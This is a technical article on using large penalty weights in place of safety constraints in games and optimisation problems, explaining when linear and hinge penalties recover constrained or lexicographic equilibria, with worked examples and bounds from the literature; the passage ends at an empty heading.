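# Large Penalties for Failure in Games: When They Recover the Safety-Constrained Equilibria

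## Games with a safety requirement and the idea of a large penalty

In optimisation and game theory, a penalty method replaces a limit on some quantity with a penalty that grows with that quantity. For example, a regulator could forbid each electricity supplier to cause more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout, or it could instead subtract from each supplier's profit a large number M times the chance of a blackout. The idea is that if M is large enough, the suppliers will behave as though the prohibition were in force. This is often true for a single decision-maker, and mathematicians have studied the conditions since the early days of nonlinear programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with curved objectives and constraints. The problem is harder with several decision-makers, because the penalty changes everyone's behaviour at once and each of them then responds to the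 changes in the others.

### Players, replies and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to every player for each profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. In the usual notation, s is the profile, s_i is player i's strategy, and s_−i is the combination of everyone else's strategies. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. When outcomes depend on chance of any kind, a player cares about expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Player i's expected utility at profile s is u_i(s).

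Averaging utilities relies on assumptions about a player's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among gambles fit an expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out these axioms and then drops one, continuity. Continuity requires that if a player ranks p above q and q above r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Anyone who gives safety absolute priority rejects this axiom, because it means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking.

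A best reply is a strategy that gives player i the highest expected utility available against s_−i. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. The proof assigns to each profile the set of all profiles in which every player best-replies to it. This set is convex, because a mixture of two best replies is itself a best reply. If a sequence of profiles converges and the best replies to them also converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the profiles, because expected utility is continuous. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some profile belongs to its own set, and that profile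 is an equilibrium. The result extends to players who choose from a continuous range, such as any number between 0 and 1, as long as utilities are continuous. The limit step can fail once safety comes first.

### Failure loss, and three ways to write the requirement

Let L_i(s) be player i's failure loss at profile s, such as the probability of an accident or the expected harm from one. The safety requirement limits this loss to at most c. Research on safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, uses the same kind of constraint. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe the learner's task as maximising expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a fixed limit.

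Because L_i is an expectation, a limit on it permits some failures. A player with a limit of 0.05 may toss a fair coin to choose between a safe action and one that fails 10% of the time. L_i also depends on what the other players do, and sometimes all the players share a single loss. In one experiment in *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), three buildings control their own heating and cooling under one cap on the total electricity they draw.

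The most literal way to impose the requirement is the constrained game. Given the others' play, player i solves

maximise u_i(t, s_−i) over the strategies t with L_i(t, s_−i) ≤ c.

A profile in which every player does this successfully is a constrained equilibrium. The mathematical literature calls it a generalised Nash equilibrium and usually has the players minimise costs, whereas here they maximise utilities; only the signs differ. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, trace the idea to a 1952 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. Unlike in an ordinary game, the other players' choices affect which strategies a player may use, not just how good those strategies are.

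That change can alter the set of equilibria even in a small game. In an example from the same survey, two players pick numbers x_1 and x_2 whose sum must not exceed 1. The first player wants x_1 to be as close as possible to 1, and the second wants x_2 to be as close as possible to 1/2. Without the limit, the only equilibrium is (1, 1/2). With the limit, there are infinitely many, namely every pair (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1. At (0.75, 0.25), for instance, both players want to increase their numbers, but neither can without exceeding the limit. Cao and colleagues' motivating example has the same structure. Two delivery robots, one carrying an urgent package, meet at a narrow corridor. A ban on collisions prevents a crash but doesn't determine which robot gives way, even though delaying the one with the urgent package is worse.

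Some game theorists have objected that a constrained game is not a game at all. Facchinei and Kanzow report the complaint of Tatsuro Ichiishi, who pointed out in 1983 that each player must know the others' strategies to know which of its own are allowed. If everyone moves at once, it is unclear how the constraint comes to hold. Facchinei and Kanzow think this view is too narrow, partly because engineers often use these equilibria as designs. For example, a telephone company can compute the equilibrium power levels for a bundle of interfering broadband lines and set them itself. This answer works for a central designer but is less convincing when the players are independent. In that case, the objection is a reason to consider penalties, since a penalty leaves every strategy available at all times.

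A stricter requirement leads to the lexicographic game, named after the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters count only if the earlier ones tie. Player i solves

maximise u_i(t, s_−i) over the strategies t that make L_i(t, s_−i) as small as possible.

A profile is a lexicographic equilibrium if each player, given the others' play, first minimizes the probability of failure and then maximizes utility among the plans that achieve that minimum. This definition does not use the limit c, so a player whose risk is already far below c still gives up any amount of utility to lower it further. For example, the player prefers a plan with failure probability 0.0009 and no payoff to one with failure probability 0.0010 and an enormous payoff. Shakerinava and colleagues derive this ordering from an axiom called Safety First, which says that any positive chance of the catastrophic outcome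 makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The axiom contradicts continuity, so no ordinary expected utility function can represent the resulting preferences over all gambles. Representing them requires a pair of numbers, with the probability of safety compared first.

Without continuity, an equilibrium is also no longer guaranteed to exist. If the others' play makes two of a player's strategies equally risky, the player picks the more profitable one. But if the others' play changes so that this strategy becomes even slightly riskier, the best reply jumps to the other strategy, and the limit step in Nash's proof fails. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) shows by example that some lexicographic games have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

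The penalised game keeps all the strategies and changes the utilities. Player i solves

maximise u_i(t, s_−i) − M · P_i(t, s_−i) over all strategies t.

M is the penalty weight. P_i is either the whole failure loss L_i, which gives the linear penalty, or only the excess over the limit, max(0, L_i − c), which gives the hinge penalty. This choice determines which of the other two games the penalised game can behave like when M is large. An equilibrium of the penalised game is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a finite game, a linear penalty only changes the numbers in the payoff table, so Nash's theorem applies at every M.

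### Why people make the swap

The main reason to replace constraints that couple the players with penalties is that ordinary games, which have no such constraints, are easier to solve. In *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Ba and Pang (2018) say the purpose of their theory is to move these constraints into the objectives so that standard methods of solution and analysis can be used. Facchinei and Kanzow (2009), in *Penalty Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, judged penalty methods the only practical class of algorithms then available for the general problem. However, their penalised objectives have kinks, which cause trouble for gradient-based numerical methods.

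The appeal is, if anything, stronger in machine learning. *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalties but explains why practitioners like them. A penalty yields a single unconstrained objective that existing training software can handle directly. The method requires little more than differentiable functions, and each training step takes about as much computation as it would without the requirement. Penalties are similarly convenient with several learners. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, each agent uses a standard learning algorithm to train on its own reward minus a multiple of the shared cost, although the multiple adjusts during training rather than staying fixed at a large value.

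Ramirez and colleagues argue that the weight is the wrong thing to have to choose. Anyone can check whether a finished system meets a failure limit of 0.05, whereas a weight of 40 sets an exchange rate between performance and failure and determines the failure level only indirectly. In one case they reproduce, the goal was a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero, and reaching that level with a penalty required solving the full training problem seven times, each with a different weight. They also worry about accountability. If a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe answers but enforces this through a weight, the model may give a few in exchange for some helpfulness, and lowering the weight can look like routine tuning.

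This is a fair criticism of the linear penalty, which is its target. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt the classical methods that penalize only violations, and the hinge penalty is one of those, with the limit c explicit in its formula. The criticism also leaves open what happens when M is very large, since a penalty that outweighs any available gain might work as well as a ban. Whether it does is a mathematical question, which a small example helps to answer.

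### Two operators

Two companies operate neighbouring plants. Each chooses how much to cut corners on maintenance, a number x between 0 (not at all) and 1 (as much as possible). Cutting corners saves money, so operator i gains

u_i = 3x_i.

It also raises the risk of failure, mainly at the operator's own plant but slightly at the neighbour's too. With j standing for the other operator,

L_i = 0.1x_i + 0.02x_j,

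and the safety requirement is that neither risk exceed c = 0.05.

Without the requirement or any penalty, the game is trivial. Operator i's utility rises by 0.3 for every extra 0.1 of corner-cutting, whatever the neighbour does, so x_i = 1 is always its only best reply. Randomising does not help, since any weight on lower values of x_i lowers its average utility. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (1, 1), where each operator gains 3 and bears a failure risk of 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, well over twice the limit. Both choices are rational, because failure does not enter either operator's utility. A suitable penalty brings both risks down to exactly 0.05, as the section on constrained equilibria shows.

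As M grows, in this game or any other, the equilibria of the penalised game may converge to one profile or keep moving among several. When strategies come from a closed and bounded set, as they do here, any infinite sequence of equilibria has a convergent subsequence, even if the full sequence does not converge.

Even if they do settle, the profile they approach may not be an equilibrium of the game the designer had in mind, whether constrained or lexicographic. It might satisfy the safety limit but leave some player with a better permitted reply, or it might violate the limit.

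The last question is whether a finite weight suffices or M must go to infinity. It matters more than the other two to anyone implementing the penalty, because they have to choose a number. Having several players complicates the answer because, as Ba and Pang point out, the weight that one player's problem needs can depend on the rivals' strategies, and a single weight has to work for all of those strategies. If the penalty is exact, the penalized game has the same equilibria as the constrained game at every weight above some finite threshold. An asymptotic penalty recovers the constrained equilibria only in the limit, so at any finite weight the players' strategies are still somewhat off.

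## Which requirement a large penalty stands for

A safety requirement can take three forms, and a penalty that reproduces one may not reproduce the others. A limit above zero, such as c = 0.01, allows any risk up to that limit. A limit of zero forbids every strategy with any chance of failure, so a player with no risk-free strategy has no permitted move. Under strict priority, the rule of the lexicographic game, that player can still choose the strategy with the lowest failure loss. A linear penalty with a growing weight leads to strict priority, while a hinge penalty leads to the limit in its formula. An example with a single decision-maker and three options shows the difference.

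### Three options under two penalties

A shipping company must decide what to do with a ship. The fast route has a utility of 10 and a failure probability of 0.02. The slow route has a utility of 6 and a failure probability of 0.001. Staying in port has a utility of 5 and never fails.

Under a linear penalty with weight M, the fast route scores 10 − 0.02M, the slow route scores 6 − 0.001M, and staying in port scores 5. The slow route has 4 units less utility than the fast route, but its failure probability is 0.019 lower, so it scores higher than the fast route when M exceeds 4/0.019, or about 210.5. Staying in port has 1 unit less utility than the slow route but removes the remaining 0.001 of failure probability, so it scores highest for every M above 1000.

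The same arithmetic works for any finite list of options. The safer of two options scores higher once M exceeds the utility it gives up divided by the failure loss it removes. Options with equal losses receive equal penalties, so the one with more utility scores higher at every M. A large enough M therefore selects the same options as strict priority, and the next section works out how large it must be.

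But if the company can randomise, no finite weight reproduces strict priority's whole ranking. Suppose it takes the fast route with probability 4.9% and otherwise stays in port. This gamble has a failure probability of 0.00098, just under the slow route's 0.001, so strict priority ranks it higher despite its lower utility (5.245 against 6). The linear penalty gives the same ranking only when M exceeds 0.755/0.00002 = 37,750, and gambles with even closer failure probabilities need even higher weights. This doesn't change what the company does, since it stays in port anyway, but it matters in games, where another player's choice can bring the losses of two options arbitrarily close together.

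If a limit of 0.01 replaces strict priority, the fast route exceeds the limit and the slow route is far below it, so the company does best by mixing the two until it reaches the limit. If p is the probability of taking the fast route, then 0.02p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.01, which gives p = 0.009/0.019, or about 0.474. The expected utility is 6 + 4p, or about 7.89. Mixing the fast route with staying in port is worse, since it reaches the limit at p = 0.5 with a utility of 7.5.

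No linear weight makes the 47.4% mixture the only best choice. Under a linear penalty, a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores, so it can't beat the better part. At exactly M = 4/0.019, the two routes score the same, so every mixture of them does too, and so does taking the fast route every time. If the company can't randomise, its best permitted choice is the slow route, and a linear penalty with any weight between 210.5 and 1000 leads to that choice.

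Ramirez and colleagues prove that in some other problems, no weight makes the constrained solution even tie for best. In their example, a decision-maker picks x between 0 and π/2 to minimise a loss of cos x, while keeping a risk of sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The constrained solution is x = arcsin ε, where the risk equals ε. If the decision-maker instead minimises the loss plus a weight times the risk, every weight below 1 gives x = π/2, the riskiest choice, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which has no risk. At a weight of 1, these two extremes tie and everything between them is worse. They saw a similar jump when they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Of 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge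 that a finer search might have found a weight that hits the target.

The hinge penalty is zero up to the failure probability limit of 0.01 and rises by M per unit above it. As the company shifts probability from the slow route to the fast one, its utility before the penalty rises by 210.5 per unit of added failure probability. If M is above 210.5, the company therefore stops exactly at the limit. At M = 300, for example, the mixture at the limit scores 7.89, while the fast route scores 10 − 300 × 0.01 = 7. At M = 200 the fast route scores 8, so the weight is too small.

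| Weight M | Best choice under the linear penalty | Best choice under the hinge penalty, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | fast route (failure probability 0.02) | fast route (0.02) |
| 300 | slow route (0.001) | mixture of fast and slow (0.01) |
| 2000 | stay in port (0) | mixture of fast and slow (0.01) |

An oversized weight therefore does harm with the linear penalty but not with the hinge penalty. Zhong, Shimizu and Chen (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study self-driving cars in traffic games where each car must keep its collision risk below a limit. They found that an earlier method, which used an exponential penalty with a hand-set weight, led to collisions when the weight was small and to overly cautious driving when it was large. The excess caution is consistent with an exponential penalty, which never falls to zero.

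When the limit is zero, the two penalties are the same, because failure loss is never negative and so its excess over zero is the loss itself. A limit of zero and strict priority also select the same option whenever some option is free of risk. If the port closes, no option is free of risk, so a limit of zero has no solution, but strict priority still selects the slow route, as does a linear penalty with any weight above 210.5.

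Shakerinava and colleagues compare the same requirements in a path-planning problem, where an agent's shortest route to a target crosses an unsafe region. The quantity to minimize is the length of the path, and the risk is the share of the path inside the region. The agent goes around the region under strict priority or a risk limit of zero, but can cut through it under a limit above zero or a penalty with a moderate weight.

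The hinge penalty has to apply to the failure probability of the whole mixture. If a regulator instead charges each route separately for its excess and then averages the charges, the fast route scores 10 − 0.01M and the slow route scores 6. The company then switches from one to the other at M = 400 and has no reason to mix. So a hinge penalty, unlike a linear one, can't be applied just by changing the numbers in a payoff table. Nash's existence proof still works, because the score is continuous and is concave in the player's own probabilities.

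### What the axioms permit

A linear penalty only approaches strict priority because it satisfies the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern at every finite weight M, so some small risk of failure is always worth taking for a better outcome. For example, a plan with a utility of 10 and a failure probability of ε is as good as a safe plan with a utility of 5 when 10 − εM = 5, or ε = 5/M. The largest risk the player accepts falls from 0.005 at M = 1000 to 0.000005 at M = 1,000,000, and it stays above zero for every finite M.

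Under the Safety First axiom, the acceptable risk is zero. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the axiom conflicts with continuity by taking two safe gambles, one better than the other, and mixing the better one with the catastrophic outcome. The mixture is worse than the other safe gamble if it contains any chance of catastrophe and better if it contains none, so the equally good mixture that continuity requires doesn't exist.

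In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences without continuity still have expected utilities if they satisfy the remaining axioms, but each utility is a list of numbers that the player compares in dictionary order. The remaining axioms are completeness (the player can compare any two gambles), transitivity (the comparisons never run in a circle) and independence. Independence says that if a player prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change the preference.

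Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof for n possible outcomes. They write each gamble as a list of probabilities and, for every pair that the player ranks, subtract the worse gamble from the better. Independence guarantees that these differences form a convex cone that doesn't contain zero. There is therefore a plane through zero such that every difference lies either in the plane or on the same side of it. The direction perpendicular to that plane gives the first utility function. Pairs whose difference lies in the plane tie on this utility, and repeating the argument inside the plane gives a second utility function to break those ties. Each round removes a dimension, so the process ends after at most n − 1 rounds.

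Hausner's theorem leaves the number of levels open, and the Safety First axiom reduces it to two. Shakerinava and colleagues assume completeness, transitivity and independence for all gambles, but continuity only for the safe ones. They prove that each safe outcome then has utility (0, u) and the catastrophic outcome has utility (−1, 0). The expected first number is minus the probability of failure, so the player compares failure probabilities first. Economists had already used similar rules for investors. Blume and colleagues describe one from John Chipman that minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth among gambles with the same probability of ruin. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) traces the idea to a 1952 criterion by A. D. Roy, which ranks portfolios by their probability of falling below a disaster level.

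A linear penalty with M equal to ordinary infinity does not represent strict priority. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but cause a fatal reaction with probability 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has infinite disutility, so does any positive probability of death, so the three drugs tie and the doctor may choose any of them. Lists of utilities avoid this because 0.2 and 0.01 remain different numbers. The hyperreals, a number system that contains infinite quantities of different sizes, also avoid it. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves that a single hyperreal-valued utility can represent preferences with strict priorities. For a catastrophe, this amounts to a linear penalty with an infinite M, under which 0.2M is more than 0.01M.

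A limit above zero departs further from expected utility, because it also breaks independence. Under the limit of 0.01, the shipping company prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast one isn't allowed. Suppose the company instead compares equal mixtures of each route with staying in port. The fast-route mixture has a failure probability of exactly 0.01 and a utility of 7.5, while the slow-route mixture has a utility of 5.5. Both are allowed, so the company prefers the fast-route mixture. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the same point about constrained Markov decision processes, the step-by-step version of this problem used in reinforcement learning, and finds that they can violate continuity as well. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, this is why the best policy in a constrained process may have to randomise, whereas under strict priority at least one best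 policy is always deterministic.

### The case against strict priority

Strict priority accepts any loss of utility for a lower risk, so the shipping company would stay in port even if the slow route's utility rose from 6 to 6 million. With a linear penalty at M = 1000, it would sail at that utility. The objection to strict priority therefore also applies to raising M without bound.

Philosophers have debated this problem in ethics, where some theories give one duty absolute priority over lesser goods. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how such a theory should treat an action that only might violate the duty. The theory could forbid the action at any positive probability of violation, but nearly everything a person does might, for example, break a forgotten promise. It could forbid the action only when the violation is certain, but then the duty almost never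 applies. Or it could set a threshold probability, but then it may allow two actions separately and forbid them together. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, two independent voyages that each fail with probability 0.008 are acceptable separately but not together, because the chance that at least one fails is about 0.016.

Defenders of strict priority usually accept some kind of threshold. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2020) argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. As Smith explains it, the decision-maker ignores every outcome whose probability is below a small threshold and applies strict priority to the rest. The rule then permits someone to drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a minute risk of killing somebody on the way. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) proposes a related rule that first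 filters out some actions on grounds of duty and then maximises over those that remain.

Smith points out that, with a threshold, whether a risk can be ignored depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a huge pile of painkillers contains ten poisoned pills. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, the probability of each may fall below the threshold, so the decision-maker can ignore all ten. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" counts as one outcome, its probability may exceed the threshold. Smith's solution is to ignore risks for being abnormal rather than improbable.

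These difficulties are less serious for a game designer than for a moral theory. A strategy covers everything a player does, so the failure loss can already include both voyages or all ten pills, and the designer decides which events count as failure. But Huemer's objection still applies if the rules apply to each voyage, or each player, separately. If ten companies each keep their failure probability at 0.01 and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%.

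A more direct defence of strict priority is that it sacrifices little when several good options tie for the lowest risk. Huemer considers a version of this defence in which the absolute ban covers only intentional harm, but doubts that people can ever be completely certain of their own intentions. A designer can choose a failure that is easier to rule out, such as a machine crossing a physical barrier. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. If every useful option carries some risk, a limit above zero is usually more sensible, and it requires the hinge penalty. A large linear penalty is enough when players can avoid the failure entirely without giving up too much. Proposals for machines that let their operators switch them off, such as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025),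 use strict priority in this way, and the section on shutdown games examines them.

### What the limit applies to

When a player acts over many steps, the designer also has to decide what the failure loss measures. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of safety constraint. Some limit an expected total, such as the average number of steps a robot spends in unsafe states. Others limit the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe state, or require every step to be safe with certainty.

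A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is stricter than the same limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of an unsafe step at each time. That sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping it below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 0.01. The reverse doesn't hold, because a robot that enters an unsafe area with probability 0.004 and then always spends five steps there meets the probability limit but has an expected count of 0.02. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a limit on expected cost can imply one on probability without being equivalent to it.

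The guarantee depends on giving every step equal weight, but reinforcement learning often discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unsafe step at time 50 counts for 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.005. A robot that is certain to fail at time 50, and only then, would satisfy a limit of 0.01 on the discounted count.

Limits on averages also allow large differences between one run and the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a machine that, at each step, either stops or takes an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to take the action five times and then stop. If only the expected damage must not exceed 5, an optimal policy is to take the action with probability 5/6 at each step and otherwise stop. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second,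 one run in six does no damage and about 13% of runs do more than 10 units.

A penalty can represent either a limit on expected damage or a limit on damage in every run, depending on whether it averages before or after taking the excess. Let D be the damage in one run. The penalty M · max(0, E[D] − 5) averages first, so it represents the limit on expected damage and is zero for the randomising policy. The penalty M · E[max(0, D − 5)] takes the excess in each run and then averages, so it is zero only if damage never exceeds 5, and it is about 2M for the randomising policy. Because the expected excess is itself a failure loss with a limit of zero, this second penalty is linear, and raising M puts avoiding any excess strictly ahead of reward.

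## How large a penalty must be for one decision-maker

A penalty weight is large enough once no gain in utility makes up for the penalty that comes with it. With one decision-maker, a single inequality limits how much avoidable failure can remain at any weight. Write x for a choice and x* for the lexicographic optimum, which has the lowest possible failure loss, L*, and the highest utility among the choices with that loss. Let x_M be a choice that maximises u(x) − M · L(x), the score under a linear penalty. Because x_M scores at least as high as x*,

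u(x_M) − M · L(x_M) ≥ u(x*) − M · L*,

and therefore

L(x_M) − L* ≤ (u(x_M) − u(x*))/M ≤ Δu/M.

Here Δu is the utility range, the most that the decision-maker's own choice can change utility. The argument holds for u and L of any shape, as long as Δu is finite.

The left side of the same inequality is never negative, so x_M always has at least as much utility as x*. If the choices form a closed and bounded set and u and L are continuous, any limit point of x_M as M grows has a loss of exactly L* and at least the utility of x*, so it is also a lexicographic optimum. A similar proof works for the hinge penalty and a limit c. As the weight goes to infinity, every limit point of the penalised solutions solves the constrained problem, a result that Janesch and Santos (1997) call the classical convergence theorem in *Exact Penalty Methods with Constrained Subproblems*. One decision-maker therefore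 gets at least an asymptotic penalty under very mild conditions, but an exact penalty requires stronger ones.

### A finite list of options

Suppose the decision-maker has finitely many options, and let δ be the loss gap, the smallest positive difference in failure loss between two of them. If M is greater than Δu/δ, then by the inequality, the loss of x_M is less than δ above the minimum. Any option without the minimum loss is at least δ above it, so x_M must have the minimum loss. All options with that loss have the same penalty, so x_M also has the highest utility among them. The linear penalty therefore selects the lexicographic optimum at every weight above Δu/δ.

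For the shipping company with three options, Δu is 5 and δ is 0.001, which gives a weight of 5000, but the true threshold is 1000. The formula overshoots because it divides the largest difference in utility by the smallest difference in loss, and here those differences come from different pairs of options. With only two options, Δu/δ equals the threshold whenever the riskier option has more utility.

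The number δ is harder to find. Two options with failure probabilities of 0.00100 and 0.00101 can require a weight a hundred times larger than two options that differ by 0.001, and few designers can estimate a failure probability to five decimal places. A designer can instead round every failure probability to the nearest 0.001 before applying the penalty. This guarantees a δ of at least 0.001, but the decision-maker then treats some options with different risks as equally safe.

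Randomising doesn't raise the threshold, because a mixture of options can't score higher than the best option in it. The same reasoning covers linear programmes, in which utility and loss are linear and the permitted region has flat sides. If the region is bounded, it has finitely many corners and some corner always has the best score, so Δu/δ applies with δ measured between corners.

A region with a curved edge has no such finite list. Suppose the available combinations of utility and failure loss fill a disc of radius 1 that touches zero loss only where utility is 0. That point is the lexicographic optimum. With a linear penalty of weight M, the optimum is instead the point with utility 1/√(1 + M²) and loss 1 − M/√(1 + M²). At M = 10, utility is about 0.1 and loss is about 0.005. The loss is positive at every finite M.

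### Three or more priorities

Some safety requirements rank several goals, such as preventing deaths first, then preventing injuries, then maximising profit. Operations researchers call such priorities preemptive. Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster studied how these priorities relate to ordinary weighted sums in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), and *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* covers how to characterise and compute weights that reproduce a strict order.

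Suitable weights always exist when there are finitely many options. Each rank's weight times its smallest gap must exceed the most that the lower ranks could add up to. If every rank is a yes-or-no question, each weight must exceed the sum of the later ones, as with 4, 2 and 1. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, a 2007 marketing research paper, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for attributes that take discrete values.

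The weights grow quickly. Suppose profit has a range of 5 and a weight of 1, the probability of injury runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the probability of death comes in steps of 0.001. The weight on injury must exceed 5/0.01 = 500. If it is 501, one step in the probability of death must outweigh the combined weighted range of injury and profit, 501 + 5 = 506, so the weight on death must exceed 506/0.001 = 506,000.

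With a continuous range of choices and three ranked priorities, the solution can be wrong even in the limit as the penalties grow. Suppose a factory chooses an accident risk d and a profit t, both between 0 and 1, and accepting risk d lets it cut pollution by 2(2 − t)√d. Its priorities, in order, are to minimise d, cut pollution and increase profit. Under strict priority it chooses d = 0, which rules out any cut in pollution, so it then maximises profit by choosing t = 1.

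Now use the weights M², M and 1, which look as though they should do the job. The factory maximises

−M²d + 2M(2 − t)√d + t.

For a given t, the best risk d satisfies √d = (2 − t)/M, and substituting it leaves a score of (2 − t)² + t. This is 4 at t = 0, 2 at t = 1 and below 4 in between, so the factory picks a profit of 0 at every M from 2 upwards. The accident risk, 4/M², goes to zero as M grows, but profit stays at 0 when it should be 1. This happens because a tiny sacrifice on the first rank gains enough on the second to outweigh the third. Weights of M³, M and 1 fix this example, because the score becomes (2 − t)²/M + t, which is highest at t = 1 once M exceeds 3. So with three ranks, the ratios between the weights matter as well as their size.

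*Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) finds a similar problem under a different ordering rule, which first makes the smallest of several numbers as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Minimising a sum of exponentials, exp(−cx_i), leads to this ordering as c grows if the set of options is "stable". Roughly, stability means that a slightly imperfect result at one rank cannot greatly distort the results at later ranks. Every region with only flat sides is stable, but some curved regions are not.

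### Multipliers and slack

For a limit c above zero, the relevant penalty is the hinge penalty. Its threshold is easiest to find in a concave problem, where the average of two choices has at least the average of their utilities and at most the average of their failure losses. This holds, for example, when the decision-maker can randomise.

Let v(c) be the highest utility available under a limit of c. In a concave problem v has diminishing returns: each further loosening of the limit adds no more utility than the one before. The multiplier, λ, is the slope of v at the chosen limit, or the utility gained per unit by which the limit is relaxed. Because of the diminishing returns, exceeding the limit by an amount e raises utility by at most λe. The hinge penalty charges Me. If M is greater than λ, any excess costs more than it brings in, and the decision-maker stays within the limit, where the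 penalty is zero and the best choice is the constrained optimum. At M = λ the constrained optimum still ties for best, but forbidden choices may tie with it. (If v has a kink at c, it has several slopes there, and M only has to exceed the smallest.)

Computing λ exactly requires solving the constrained problem, which the penalty was meant to avoid, but slack in the constraint gives an upper bound on λ. Suppose some choice has a failure loss of c − s, which is below the limit c by a margin s. Tightening the limit by s still leaves that choice available. By diminishing returns, the tightening lowers the best achievable utility by at least λs, and this drop can't exceed the utility range Δu. So λs ≤ Δu, and any M above Δu/s is enough.

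For the shipping company with a limit of 0.01, the multiplier equals the earlier threshold of about 210.5. Staying in port has a slack of 0.01, so with a utility range of 5 the bound is 5/0.01 = 500. Replacing the utility range with the difference in utility between the constrained optimum and staying in port, 7.89 − 5 = 2.89, lowers the bound to 289. The slow route has a slack of 0.009 and a difference of 1.89, which gives a bound of 210.5. This matches the multiplier because utility rises in a straight line between the slow route and the fast one.

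Both bounds date from the beginning of the subject. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, thinks the forerunner was probably the "big-M" method of linear programming, whose exact origin he could not establish. The earliest exact penalty he found for nonlinear problems is in Eremin's *The method of “penalties” in convex programming* (1967), which proved that a weight above the size of the multipliers is enough. Willard Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (1967) used a threshold of the slack type, equal to the sum of 1 and the difference in utility between a choice with slack and the optimum, divided by the slack. Burke considers Zangwill's result somewhat deeper because Eremin assumed that a multiplier exists, whereas Zangwill's argument can be used to prove it.

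A decision-maker may face several limits at once, for example on fires, leaks and injuries, with a separate multiplier for each. The threshold then depends on how the penalty combines the excesses. If it adds them, M must exceed the largest multiplier. If it counts only the largest excess, M must exceed the sum of the multipliers, because the decision-maker can break every limit by the same amount and be penalized for only one. If it takes the square root of the sum of the squared excesses, M must exceed the square root of the sum of the squared multipliers. With multipliers of 3 and 4, the three thresholds are 4, 7 and 5.

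Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, prove the general rule that if the penalty measures the excesses by some norm, the threshold is the dual norm of the multipliers. This dual norm is the largest value of λ_1e_1 + … + λ_me_m over all lists of excesses e whose norm is 1. The proof extends the one for a single limit. Exceeding the limits by e_1, …, e_m gains at most λ_1e_1 + … + λ_me_m, and that sum is at most the dual norm of the multipliers times the norm of the excesses. The slack bound also extends to several limits. If one choice stays below every limit by at least s, the sum of the multipliers is at most Δu/s, and a weight above Δu/s is enough for all three ways of combining the excesses.

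Janesch and Santos show that a designer can penalise only the difficult constraints and keep simple ones as they are, such as the rule that probabilities add up to 1. The threshold then depends only on the multipliers of the penalised constraints. Their result is for local optima and assumes conditions on curvature, but it doesn't require the problem to be concave.

### Problems that are not concave

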